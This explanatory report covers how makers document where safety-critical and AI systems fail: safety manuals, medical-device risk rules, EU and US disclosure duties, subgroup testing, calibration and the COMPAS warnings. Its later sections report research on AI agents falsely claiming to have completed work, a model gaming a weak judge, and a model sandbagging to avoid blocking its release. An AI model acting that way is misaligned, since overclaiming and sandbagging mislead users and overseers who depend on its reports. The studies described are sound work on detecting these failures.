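IEC 61508 requires a safety manual for every component that claims to comply. Annex D of part 2 specifies the manual's required contents for hardware, and Annex D of part 3 specifies them for software. The information can be spread over several documents with other titles, but it must be available to anyone who may want to build the component into a safety system.

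Buyers often see a component's certificate first, but the standard doesn't require one, and anyone can issue one. Its figures may describe only the best case, such as one favourable arrangement of the parts. A component with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply. The 61508 Association therefore advises buyers to read both documents, and warns that small print can negate an impressive headline claim.

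For hardware, the manual describes each failure mode by its effect on the component's output, since the rest of the system has to handle that effect. A temperature sensor, for example, might get stuck at its last reading. The integrator needs to know roughly how often this happens, whether the sensor's self-check would detect it, and how the self-check can fail. The manual also covers the conditions of use, such as temperature limits and maintenance. The maker must have evidence for the manual's claims.

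The association says makers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of about ten, so quoting them to two or three decimal places can mislead. It wants manuals to give a range for each rate. If the wrist system's figure of "half" comes from eight errors in 16 test cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 75%. The radiologist's own error rate is 30%, so if the true rate is at the bottom of that range, having the radiologist take over the plaster cases would increase errors. Users given only the figure of "half" would not know this was possible.

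Software manuals concentrate instead on the specification, the interfaces, the operating environment and the design assumptions, and contain little about failure modes or rates. They also describe the safe state, the condition to which the software returns after certain failures. This focus makes sense for conventional software, which doesn't wear out and tends to fail the same way whenever the same circumstances recur.

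A machine-learning component fits this division badly. It is software, but its developers know many of its weaknesses only as error rates for certain kinds of case, which is closer to how engineers describe hardware. A maker could fill in the software annex conscientiously, listing image formats and memory requirements, and never mention plaster. Error rates alone would not be enough either, because the wrist system assumes that every X-ray was taken after the injury, and no accuracy figure would show the risk of loading an older one. A useful manual would contain both the error rates and the assumptions.

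The association's checklist for manuals also covers how users can report failures to the maker. Users may not report failures even if they have an address to send them to, but without one the maker's figures won't change after the sale. The association wants data from installed equipment to replace original estimates that proved too optimistic.

### Design first, information last

Giving people a safety manual doesn't establish how much safer it makes them. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks informing users last among the ways to control a risk. The manufacturer must first look for a safer design, then add protective measures if the design is not enough, and rely on information and training for users only after that.

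For wrists in plaster, a safer design could be a model retrained on many more images of casts. A protective measure could be software that detects a cast and withholds the recommendation. Providing information would mean showing the radiologist an on-screen note about the weakness. The retrained model works whoever is on duty, and the cast detector works as long as it recognises casts, but the note works only if a busy radiologist reads it and acts differently.

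By the earlier figures, the radiologist gets about 11.2 of the 16 plaster cases right unaided, but only about 8.5 if the recommendation influences the radiologist as much as it did the mammogram readers. A note would have to undo nearly all of that influence to match the protective measure.

Medical device makers selling in Europe can't skip to the last step to save money. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers from a body that reviews devices for the European market, explains that European law requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible. They have to keep adding controls until the next one would not reduce risk further or would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Cost is not an acceptable reason to leave an unnecessary risk in place.

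### The dispute over the 2012 annex

The third step caused years of confusion in Europe. When European officials adopted the 2012 edition of the standard, they attached an annex on how it related to EU law. The annex told manufacturers not to claim any additional reduction in risk from the information they gave users. Read literally, this meant manufacturers had to warn users but assume the warnings did not reduce risk any further.

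Such a rule reflected a sensible worry that, if every warning lowered the official risk, a maker could bring almost any hazard down to an acceptable level by adding a paragraph to the manual. But some information does prevent harm. A technician who follows an instruction to unplug a machine before opening it is less likely to get an electric shock.

Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, argues that the annex had treated two kinds of information as one. The first is the list of residual risks, which are the risks that remain after all controls. European law requires this list, which resembles the side effects on a medicine leaflet, but listing a risk does not reduce it. The second is an instruction to do something specific, such as "disconnect the plug before opening the housing", which a manufacturer can count as a control.

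Information about electric shock can disclose the risk or tell users how to prevent it. Even a machine that meets every electrical safety requirement could develop a fault and shock its user. Knowing this may help a hospital decide whether to buy the machine, but it doesn't tell the user how to prevent a shock, as the instruction to unplug the machine does.

Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices in Europe, took the same position in a 2014 paper, according to the Johner Institute. The international guidance on the standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2020), also treats "information for safety" and "information on residual risk" as separate subjects. But to get the credit, the maker has to prove that the instruction is in place and works, usually through usability tests in which people try to use the device as intended.

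The line between the two kinds is blurry. A patient who reads that a medicine causes drowsiness may decide not to drive, even if nobody told them not to. A list of residual risks can likewise prevent harm if a hospital reads it and decides not to use the product. The maker still has a poor claim to credit, because it doesn't know what readers will do with the list and has proposed nothing it could test. The distinction therefore works better as a rule about what makers may claim than as a theory of how warnings affect people.

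### Fractures in small children

Suppose the wrist system's maker finds that the system performs badly on young children. One of the maker's customers is a clinic where an emergency doctor acts on the system's recommendation and a radiologist looks at an X-ray only when somebody asks. The maker considers two sentences for the instructions.

The first is "This system may miss fractures in small children." It describes a residual risk and would earn no credit. It is also a poor subgroup declaration because it gives neither an age nor an error rate. The clinic might respond by switching the system off for children, asking the doctor to be careful, or doing nothing.

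The second is "Have a radiologist read all films of children under five." This names the cases, the action and the person who has to take it, so the maker can test whether it works. Say that the system recommends discharge for 200 children under five each year, of whom ten have a fracture. The emergency doctor would catch 20% of those fractures and the radiologist 70%. The number of extra fractures caught is

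missed fractures × share of films sent to the radiologist × (radiologist's catch rate − doctor's catch rate).

If staff send every film, five more fractures are caught a year (10 × 1 × (0.7 − 0.2)). If they send half, 2.5 more are caught. The maker needs evidence for both the share of films sent and the catch rates. A usability test may overstate the share sent, because people who know they are being watched are more likely to follow instructions than a tired doctor on a night shift.

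The instruction also has drawbacks. A radiologist who also judges 70% of unbroken wrists correctly would keep 57 of the 190 healthy children for needless treatment or tests. ISO's guidance has a separate heading for risks that arise from the controls themselves, and this needless care would belong there. The clinic may also have no radiologist at night. Only the clinic knows that, so an instruction can look effective in the maker's file even though the clinic can't follow it.

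The instruction also doesn't help catch more errors if the radiologist misreads small bones too. Tests should therefore compare decisions made with and without the instruction, not just check that people understood it.

The action in the earlier FMEA row for wrists in plaster combined both kinds of information, a warning and a suggestion to order another view. On the Johner Institute's reading, only the suggestion could justify a better detection rating, and only with evidence that radiologists order the view and find fractures on it. The warning should still accompany the suggestion, because a radiologist who knows why another view is necessary can judge when a view other than the suggested one would be better.

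Makers also have to decide which residual risks to mention. BSI found the European device regulation unclear on this, because some provisions require makers to inform users of any residual risk, while another refers to the risks "required to be communicated", which suggests that others need not be. ISO 14971 leaves the choice to the maker. In 2019, BSI accepted both full and selective disclosure, provided that makers who left risks out recorded why they included or omitted each one. A complete list protects the maker from being accused of hiding a risk, but it can make the one weakness a radiologist needs to know about hard to find.

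According to BSI's answers, on-screen tips and online help can count as part of a device's documentation. A note about plaster shown beside the recommendation could therefore help to meet the duty to disclose.

### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies similar duties to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants as well as many medical devices that use AI. Article 9 ranks risk controls in much the same order as ISO 14971, with better design first and information for users last.

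Article 13 governs what the provider, usually the maker, must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The instructions for use have to cover:

- the intended purpose and the level of accuracy that the deployer can expect, with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which use of the system may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
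- performance for particular people or groups, where appropriate;
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help people interpret the output.

For the wrist system, the first item seems to cover plaster casts, since a cast is a known circumstance that lowers accuracy. The third could cover small children. The words "where appropriate" make it debatable how finely a provider must divide its patients into groups. A developer who has never tested the system on children also has no figure to disclose.

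Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a recommendation and to stop the system. Understanding is a more demanding goal than disclosure. A provider can prove disclosure by producing the instructions, but showing that a radiologist is able to understand the system's limits would require questioning the radiologist.

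The two articles also have different audiences. A hospital's purchasing department might receive everything Article 13 requires and file it without passing it on to the radiologist. Article 14 is the stronger basis for showing the radiologist a limitation, although it doesn't specify how. Neither article requires a case declaration, and general and subgroup declarations in a manual could satisfy Article 13.

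These duties, set out in Chapter III of the Act, do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of that chapter's obligations for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert*. Until then, a European hospital using the wrist system would depend mainly on medical device rules, including the duty to disclose residual risks.

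### Source attributes in US health software

The United States went further than Europe in prescribing what clinicians should be able to look up, and then reversed course. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but health providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule*, finalised in January 2024, required certified products to provide information about the predictive tools that developers supplied with them. ONC's stated aim was to give clinical users a consistent minimum of information to judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate and valid.

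The rule called these items source attributes. They include a tool's intended patients and users, and whether it is supposed to inform, augment or replace a clinician's decision. The most relevant heading here is "cautioned out-of-scope use", where developers list the tasks, situations and populations for which they caution against using the tool, along with its known risks and limitations, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025). For the wrist system, "children under five" and "wrists in plaster" would fit there, but a clinician would have to open the information to see them.

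In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the requirement, a policy less than two years old (Federal Register, 2025). Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute since they became available at the start of 2025. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had improved patient care, for instance by leading a hospital to remove a poor algorithm. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to believe the information was valuable.

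ONC had estimated that greater transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate tools. By late 2025, it saw no sign of those savings. The proposal also gave reasons unrelated to whether clinicians read the information. A new presidential order called for removing barriers to AI development, and developers of certified software complained that competitors outside the programme did not face the same duties.

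The lack of public evidence is weaker support than it first appears. Hospitals have little reason to publish how often staff open an information page, and these pages had been available for less than a year. The report that clinicians had no time for them came from companies that bore the cost of supplying them. The information could also be useful even if no doctor opened it during a consultation. An administrator who read "not for children under five" while setting up the software could switch it off in the children's department. ONC's complaint covered administrators too, but ONC did not show that they had ignored the pages.

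Even so, the explanation is plausible for overseers. A radiologist with 30 seconds for an image is unlikely to look through a list of attributes. ONC also assumed in its savings estimate that people would act on information once they had access to it, an assumption that the European annex was meant to forbid manufacturers from making.

The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the criteria for decision support as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed only 14. The final rule, published on October 28, 2026, still abolishes the source attribute requirements, effective December 28, 2026. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of the predictive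 tools they supply.

ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut compliance costs and support innovation. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the government estimates savings of more than $1.5 billion from the whole rule, not just the part on decision support.

Developers may keep supplying the information, but certification no longer requires them to. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises health providers to review their software contracts, because many of the removed capabilities will now depend on what those contracts require. A large hospital group may be able to insist on a list of known limitations, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for. The abolished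 list of attributes would make a reasonable first draft of its request.

### The FDA's labelling guidance

Developers whose software counts as a medical device still have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The wrist system would fall into this group, because it analyses X-rays to help decide a patient's treatment. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA published in January 2025, recommends what the labelling of such devices should contain. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers the way a regulation does.

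The draft recommends that labelling explain the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. Some of these limitations may be too minor for a formal warning. For example, the draft suggests that users who suspect a patient has a rare form of a disease could benefit from knowing that the training data included only a few patients with that form. It also offers a sample model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits.

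With a limitation like that, the doctor must still recognise the rare form, remember the label and decide what to do. For wrists in plaster, the maker could take over two of those tasks by having the software detect the cast and display a request for another view.

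## How can an automated system work out where it will fail?

A hazard analysis depends on people imagining how a system could go wrong. Developers can also gather evidence from the system's behaviour. They can test it on different groups of cases, measure how far a new case differs from the training data, or use the system's confidence in each answer. If the system is a language model, they can ask it to predict whether it will succeed or to explain its mistakes.

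### Testing by subgroup

To write a subgroup declaration, a developer can run the system on cases with known answers, sort them into groups and count the errors in each. This requires a record of which group each case belongs to. If nobody noted which patients wore a cast, the wrist system's eight errors on those patients would be counted only in its overall error rate of 10%.

A group with no errors in testing can still be risky if it is small. Suppose the developer checks 60 discharge recommendations for children and finds every one correct. A system that is wrong about one child in 20 would have a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of producing this result. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such cases. After n cases with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 60 cases, that is 5%.

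The number of cases the developer needs depends on the claim. The radiologist is wrong 30% of the time, and ten error-free cases are enough to suggest that the system does better than that. To claim that at most 1% of discharges are wrong, the developer needs 300 error-free cases from the same group. If one patient in 1,000 has a metal plate in the wrist, the developer would have to collect X-rays from about 300,000 patients to find 300 with a plate.

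### Searching for weak subgroups

The developer may never think of checking wrists in plaster, so software can search for the groups of patients where the model often fails. With ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether they wear a cast or are over 65, it can check 180 groups that combine two facts and 960 that combine three. If nobody recorded such facts, the software can instead cluster X-rays that the model processes in similar ways and pick out the clusters with many errors. A person then has to look at the images and work out what they share. Sometimes they share nothing that a radiologist could recognise, so the developer can't declare the weakness even though the software has found it.

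Searching many groups also turns up groups that only appear to be weak spots. Suppose the system's true error rate is 10% everywhere, and the developer has 20 test cases in each of the 180 groups. By chance alone, about 4.3% of the groups, or about eight, would contain five or more errors, at least two and a half times the expected number. If the hospital declared these groups as failure modes, the radiologist would take over cases that the system handles better.

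The developer could require stronger evidence, such as nine errors out of 20. This would make a false positive unlikely in any of the 180 groups, but it would miss a group with a true error rate of 30%, three times the average, about nine times out of ten.

Testing the suspicious groups again on fresh cases works better. Each of the eight false finds would have only a 4.3% chance of showing five or more errors again, so usually all eight would be ruled out. A group with a true error rate of 50% would almost always fail again. The second test also gives a more accurate error rate to declare, because chance usually inflates the measured error rate of the worst group in a search.

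### Inputs unlike the training data

A test can't reveal errors on a kind of case that it doesn't contain, such as a wrist in a new type of cast. To flag such cases, developers can add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. One type of detector uses the list of numbers that an image model computes from each X-ray before it gives an answer. Similar images produce similar lists, so the detector flags an X-ray if its list is more than a set distance from the nearest lists for the training images. Developers can also train several models separately and flag the cases on which they disagree.

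A system's confidence score is a poor guide to where it will fail. A classifier that chooses between "fracture" and "no fracture" has to divide 100% between them, even when it is given an X-ray of a body part it wasn't trained on, such as a foot, and it may well give one answer 99%.

These detectors look for only one source of uncertainty. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that uncertainty can come from randomness in the cases themselves or from limits in what the model has learned. A detector may pass an image of an ordinary wrist with a crack too faint for anyone to see, because nothing about the image is new.

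When a problem is rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose the detector flags nine out of ten wrists in the new cast and 5% of all other X-rays. If ten of the hospital's next 1,000 patients wear the new cast, the detector raises about 59 flags, only nine of them for the cast. A higher limit for flagging would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the new casts.

The system also won't necessarily fail on an unfamiliar image. It may read the new cast correctly, and it may fail on images that look normal, such as an X-ray from before the fall. A flag can support at most a vague case declaration, "this image is unlike those the system learned from", which gives the radiologist a reason for doubt but doesn't indicate what to check.

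Someone also has to report what such checks find. *Extending AI Failure Modes*, an online essay on AI governance, describes a hypothetical developer who discovers an unfamiliar condition that breaks the model but doesn't document it for the team that approves the system's use.

### Calibration and abstention

If confidence scores are well calibrated, nine in ten of the recommendations marked "90%" are correct. To measure how far the scores depart from this, developers sort cases into bands by stated confidence and average the gaps:

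calibration error = sum over bands of (share of cases in the band × gap between the band's accuracy and its average confidence).

A score can pass this test and still not show where the system is likely to fail. Suppose the wrist system marks all 100 of its discharge recommendations "90%" and 90 are right, so the calibration error is zero. The radiologist sees the same score on wrists in plaster, where the system is right half of the time, and on other wrists, where it is right 98% of the time. The score is calibrated overall but not within each group. According to Sargeant and colleagues, developers rarely check calibration even across the whole population.

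A separate measure, the AUROC, shows how well the scores distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct recommendation has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, while random scores or a constant score of 90% give 0.5.

Now suppose a better version of the system gives three different scores.

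| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 1 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 70% | 20 | 6 |

These scores are calibrated, and they also separate safer recommendations from riskier ones. The hospital can therefore set a minimum confidence, have the system abstain when its confidence is lower, and leave those patients to the radiologist, who is right 70% of the time.

| Minimum confidence | Cases the system answers | Error rate on those cases | Correct decisions out of 100, with the radiologist deciding the rest |
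|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 80% | 80 | 5% | 90 |
| 95% | 50 | 2% | 84 |

As the system answers fewer cases, its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 10% to 2%. A maker could advertise this as a fivefold improvement, but the hospital would make six more mistakes because the radiologist does no better than the system on the 20 least certain cases and worse on the next 30. Error rates on answered cases mean little unless the buyer also knows how many cases the system left out and who decided those cases.

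If the system had stated 99%, 95% and 90% instead, it would have ranked the cases in the same order, but its calibration error would have been six percentage points, and a rule to abstain below 80% would never have applied. Developers can often correct this kind of overconfidence by comparing stated confidence with results on past cases and adjusting the scores, but this will not help if the ranking is wrong.

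Abstention can also treat groups unequally. Sargeant and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender whose model has less data on some groups of applicants. Its predictions for those groups are less certain, so their members go to manual review more often and wait longer than other applicants with similar finances. Abstention may also lower accuracy in the group that the system already serves worst. Suppose the wrist system is confident about eight of the 16 wrists in plaster and wrong about six of those eight. Abstaining on the other eight would cut its accuracy on the plaster cases it still decides from 50% to 25%.

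Sargeant and colleagues prefer to keep the prediction and add a yellow warning flag, which they consider easier to defend under UK equality law. They leave open whether the flag improves decisions.

### Language models' forecasts of their own success

A language model can state its confidence in words before it attempts a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success. Most still did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from the ones they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

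The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts as failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at distinguishing tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. All the models made roughly rational choices given their forecasts, so it was errors in the forecasts that cost them money.

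Seeing the work in progress did not reliably improve models' forecasts. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software repairs and gave a new forecast after each step. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models as agents, which carried out tasks over many steps using software tools. The agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent running on the same model predicted whether each attempt would succeed.

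| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before the work | Average forecast after the work | Average forecast after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Forecasts made after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Forecasts made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, possibly because a plausible-looking solution reassured the reviewing agent. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be chance. Doubts that grew during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17% between the first and third quarters of the work, but it fell slightly more on tasks the agent went on to solve.

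Asking the second agent to look for bugs made its forecasts less optimistic and sometimes led it to declare a specific failure. One task was to make the search function of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return an extra field. An ordinary review gave the repair an 85% chance of success. The agent looking for bugs gave it 25% and explained that a later function would leave the new field out of the results. The repair failed. A developer could check that explanation in a minute, which makes it more useful than the lower forecast. In another failed task, however, the agent looking for bugs found only "minor concerns" and still gave 85%.

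For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered forecasts about equally for good and bad repairs. It reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while a simple statistical correction of the original forecasts reduced it to 0.01. The correction does not change the ranking of the tasks, so a developer would have well-calibrated percentages but still almost no idea which repairs to check.

### Training a model to forecast

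Those forecasts came from models without special training for the purpose. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by rewarding accurate forecasts. At each step the agent states a probability of success, c, and once the task is over it receives

reward = 1 − (c − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honest forecasts earn the most on average. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 and stating 90% earns only 0.43.

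On simulated household tasks, training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. But in separate tests on recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the trained forecasts in two of three environments. The forecasts still had some predictive ability after Hathidara removed the influence of both factors.

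The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Training therefore produced something closer to a subgroup declaration ("this is a kind of task I often fail") than a case declaration about the current attempt. The online experiments used a small model, and larger models might learn more. They also used one training run for each version of the reward.

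### Asking a model to describe its weaknesses

If a model could list its own weak spots, it would need much less testing. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked models' self-descriptions against nine sets of behavioural tests in *Strangers to Themselves*. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in subjects from law to mathematics. A useful self-description would at least identify the subjects in which this happens most. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of forecast and the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

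| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, from a general description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

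Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. The one consistent effect was more flattering answers. Models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. This held for recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

A hospital that asked a language model where it fails would therefore get something like a slightly toned-down general warning about AI. The hospital would learn more by testing the model, or even by reading other models' test results.

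### Reports on finished work

A report on finished work should be easier to get right than a forecast, because an agent's record shows which files it opened and which tests it ran. "I did not read these six files" is a simple case declaration that the agent can make from that record.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve current models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. Tasks included vetting mathematical proofs and looking for security problems in a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to process, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed that the review was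 complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap and 19.6% admitted it.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, so an admission was a good reason to check the files again, but few agents made one.

These rates may be higher than in ordinary work, because the researchers chose demanding tasks after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, most overstated the success of the work. In one session, an agent reported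 that its repair would create some missing database tables, but the repair discarded every command that was supposed to create them. The user found out when the same errors came back.

Admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records, though by the rule of three, up to about 14% of such admissions could still be false.

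Some models report faults without good reason. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B reported traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 2.5% or fewer. Some of Llama's reports may be true, since it may sometimes invent citations without being trained to.

Detailed self-criticism isn't a sign of good judgement either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise a teenager's writing. Of the six, DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations of its mistakes, often describing its own reasoning as stereotyped, but it also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. The test was narrow, but it is a reason to be careful with a model that criticises itself fluently.

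Checking an agent's report against the record of what it did works better than trusting the report alone. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the preceding work, guided by their list of common false claims. It scored 93.06% on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A developer can use the detector to find out that an agent never ran a test, but not to find a bug that left no trace in the record.

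### Training models to confess

Agents may overstate their work because training rewards answers that look successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that incentive. After its main answer, the model writes a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another by admitting to the cheating.

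Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easier way to earn the second reward. If a false confession fools the judge half of the time, telling the truth earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half of the time. The judge can easily verify a confession that points to the exact line where the model cheated.

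In an experiment that supports the argument, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences with a set number of words, using a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

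On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, so the share of failures it didn't confess to depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be one in ten if the model broke them in 44% of cases, and half if it did so in 8.8%. The figure comes from the company that developed the method, which calls the work a proof of concept.

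In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made little difference to confessions when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made the model more likely to confess plainly that this behavior had caused it to fail an instruction. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a score that would stop its release.

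Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. This limits how much confessions could help the radiologist. A language model that reads X-rays might confess that it used only two of the three views it was told to check, but it could not confess to missing a crack it never detected, which is the error the radiologist most needs to hear about.

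### Failures nobody has thought of

Some fractures do not show on an X-ray. If the developer of the wrist system tested it against radiologists' readings of the same X-rays, the test would count discharging a patient with such a fracture as a success.

A subgroup search would find nothing, because the test data contain no such errors. The images look ordinary, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag them. The developer would have calibrated the confidence scores against the same mistaken answers. A language model could truthfully report that it had followed every instruction, because nobody had told it to consider injuries that X-rays miss. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's confessions may honestly answer the questions people ask, but not those they "did not know to ask".

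The hospital can still estimate how often such failures happen, even if it can't name them. It could pick 300 discharged patients at random and give each a more sensitive scan a week later. If the scans found no fractures, the rule of three would put the share of discharged patients with a missed fracture at no more than about 1%, whatever the cause. If they found some, staff could look for what those patients had in common and write a declaration about it. The estimate would apply only to similar patients, though, and only to injuries that the scan can show. If nobody had thought to check for infection, both the system and the follow-up could miss a dangerously infected wrist.

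## Do general warnings change decisions?

A general warning is the easiest declaration to write, because it doesn't require finding out where a system fails. The best-known example is the written warning that Wisconsin judges must receive with a defendant's risk score. Researchers have since tested versions of that warning on members of the public.

### The Loomis case

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS predicts recidivism, or whether a person will commit another crime. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview, compares the defendant with people who have a similar history, and gives three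 scores from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three.

The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, and gave this as one of the reasons for ruling out probation. His two sentences added up to 11 years, six of them in confinement. Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret, that the scores described a group when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took his sex into account.

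In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five cautions.

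| Caution | What the judge still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores | Whether the score counts something twice that the judge has already considered |
| The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual | Whether this defendant is typical of the group |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk | How far to discount a score, and for whom |
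| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating | Whether scores in Wisconsin are too high or too low |
| Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by the Department of Corrections about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | What the score is worth at sentencing |

The third caution comes closest to a subgroup declaration, but the court had the information to write a better one. Its opinion cites an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which concluded that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The caution mentions only the first error and gives no rates. It might lead a judge to discount a black defendant's high score, but it gives the judge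 no reason to re-examine a white defendant's low score.

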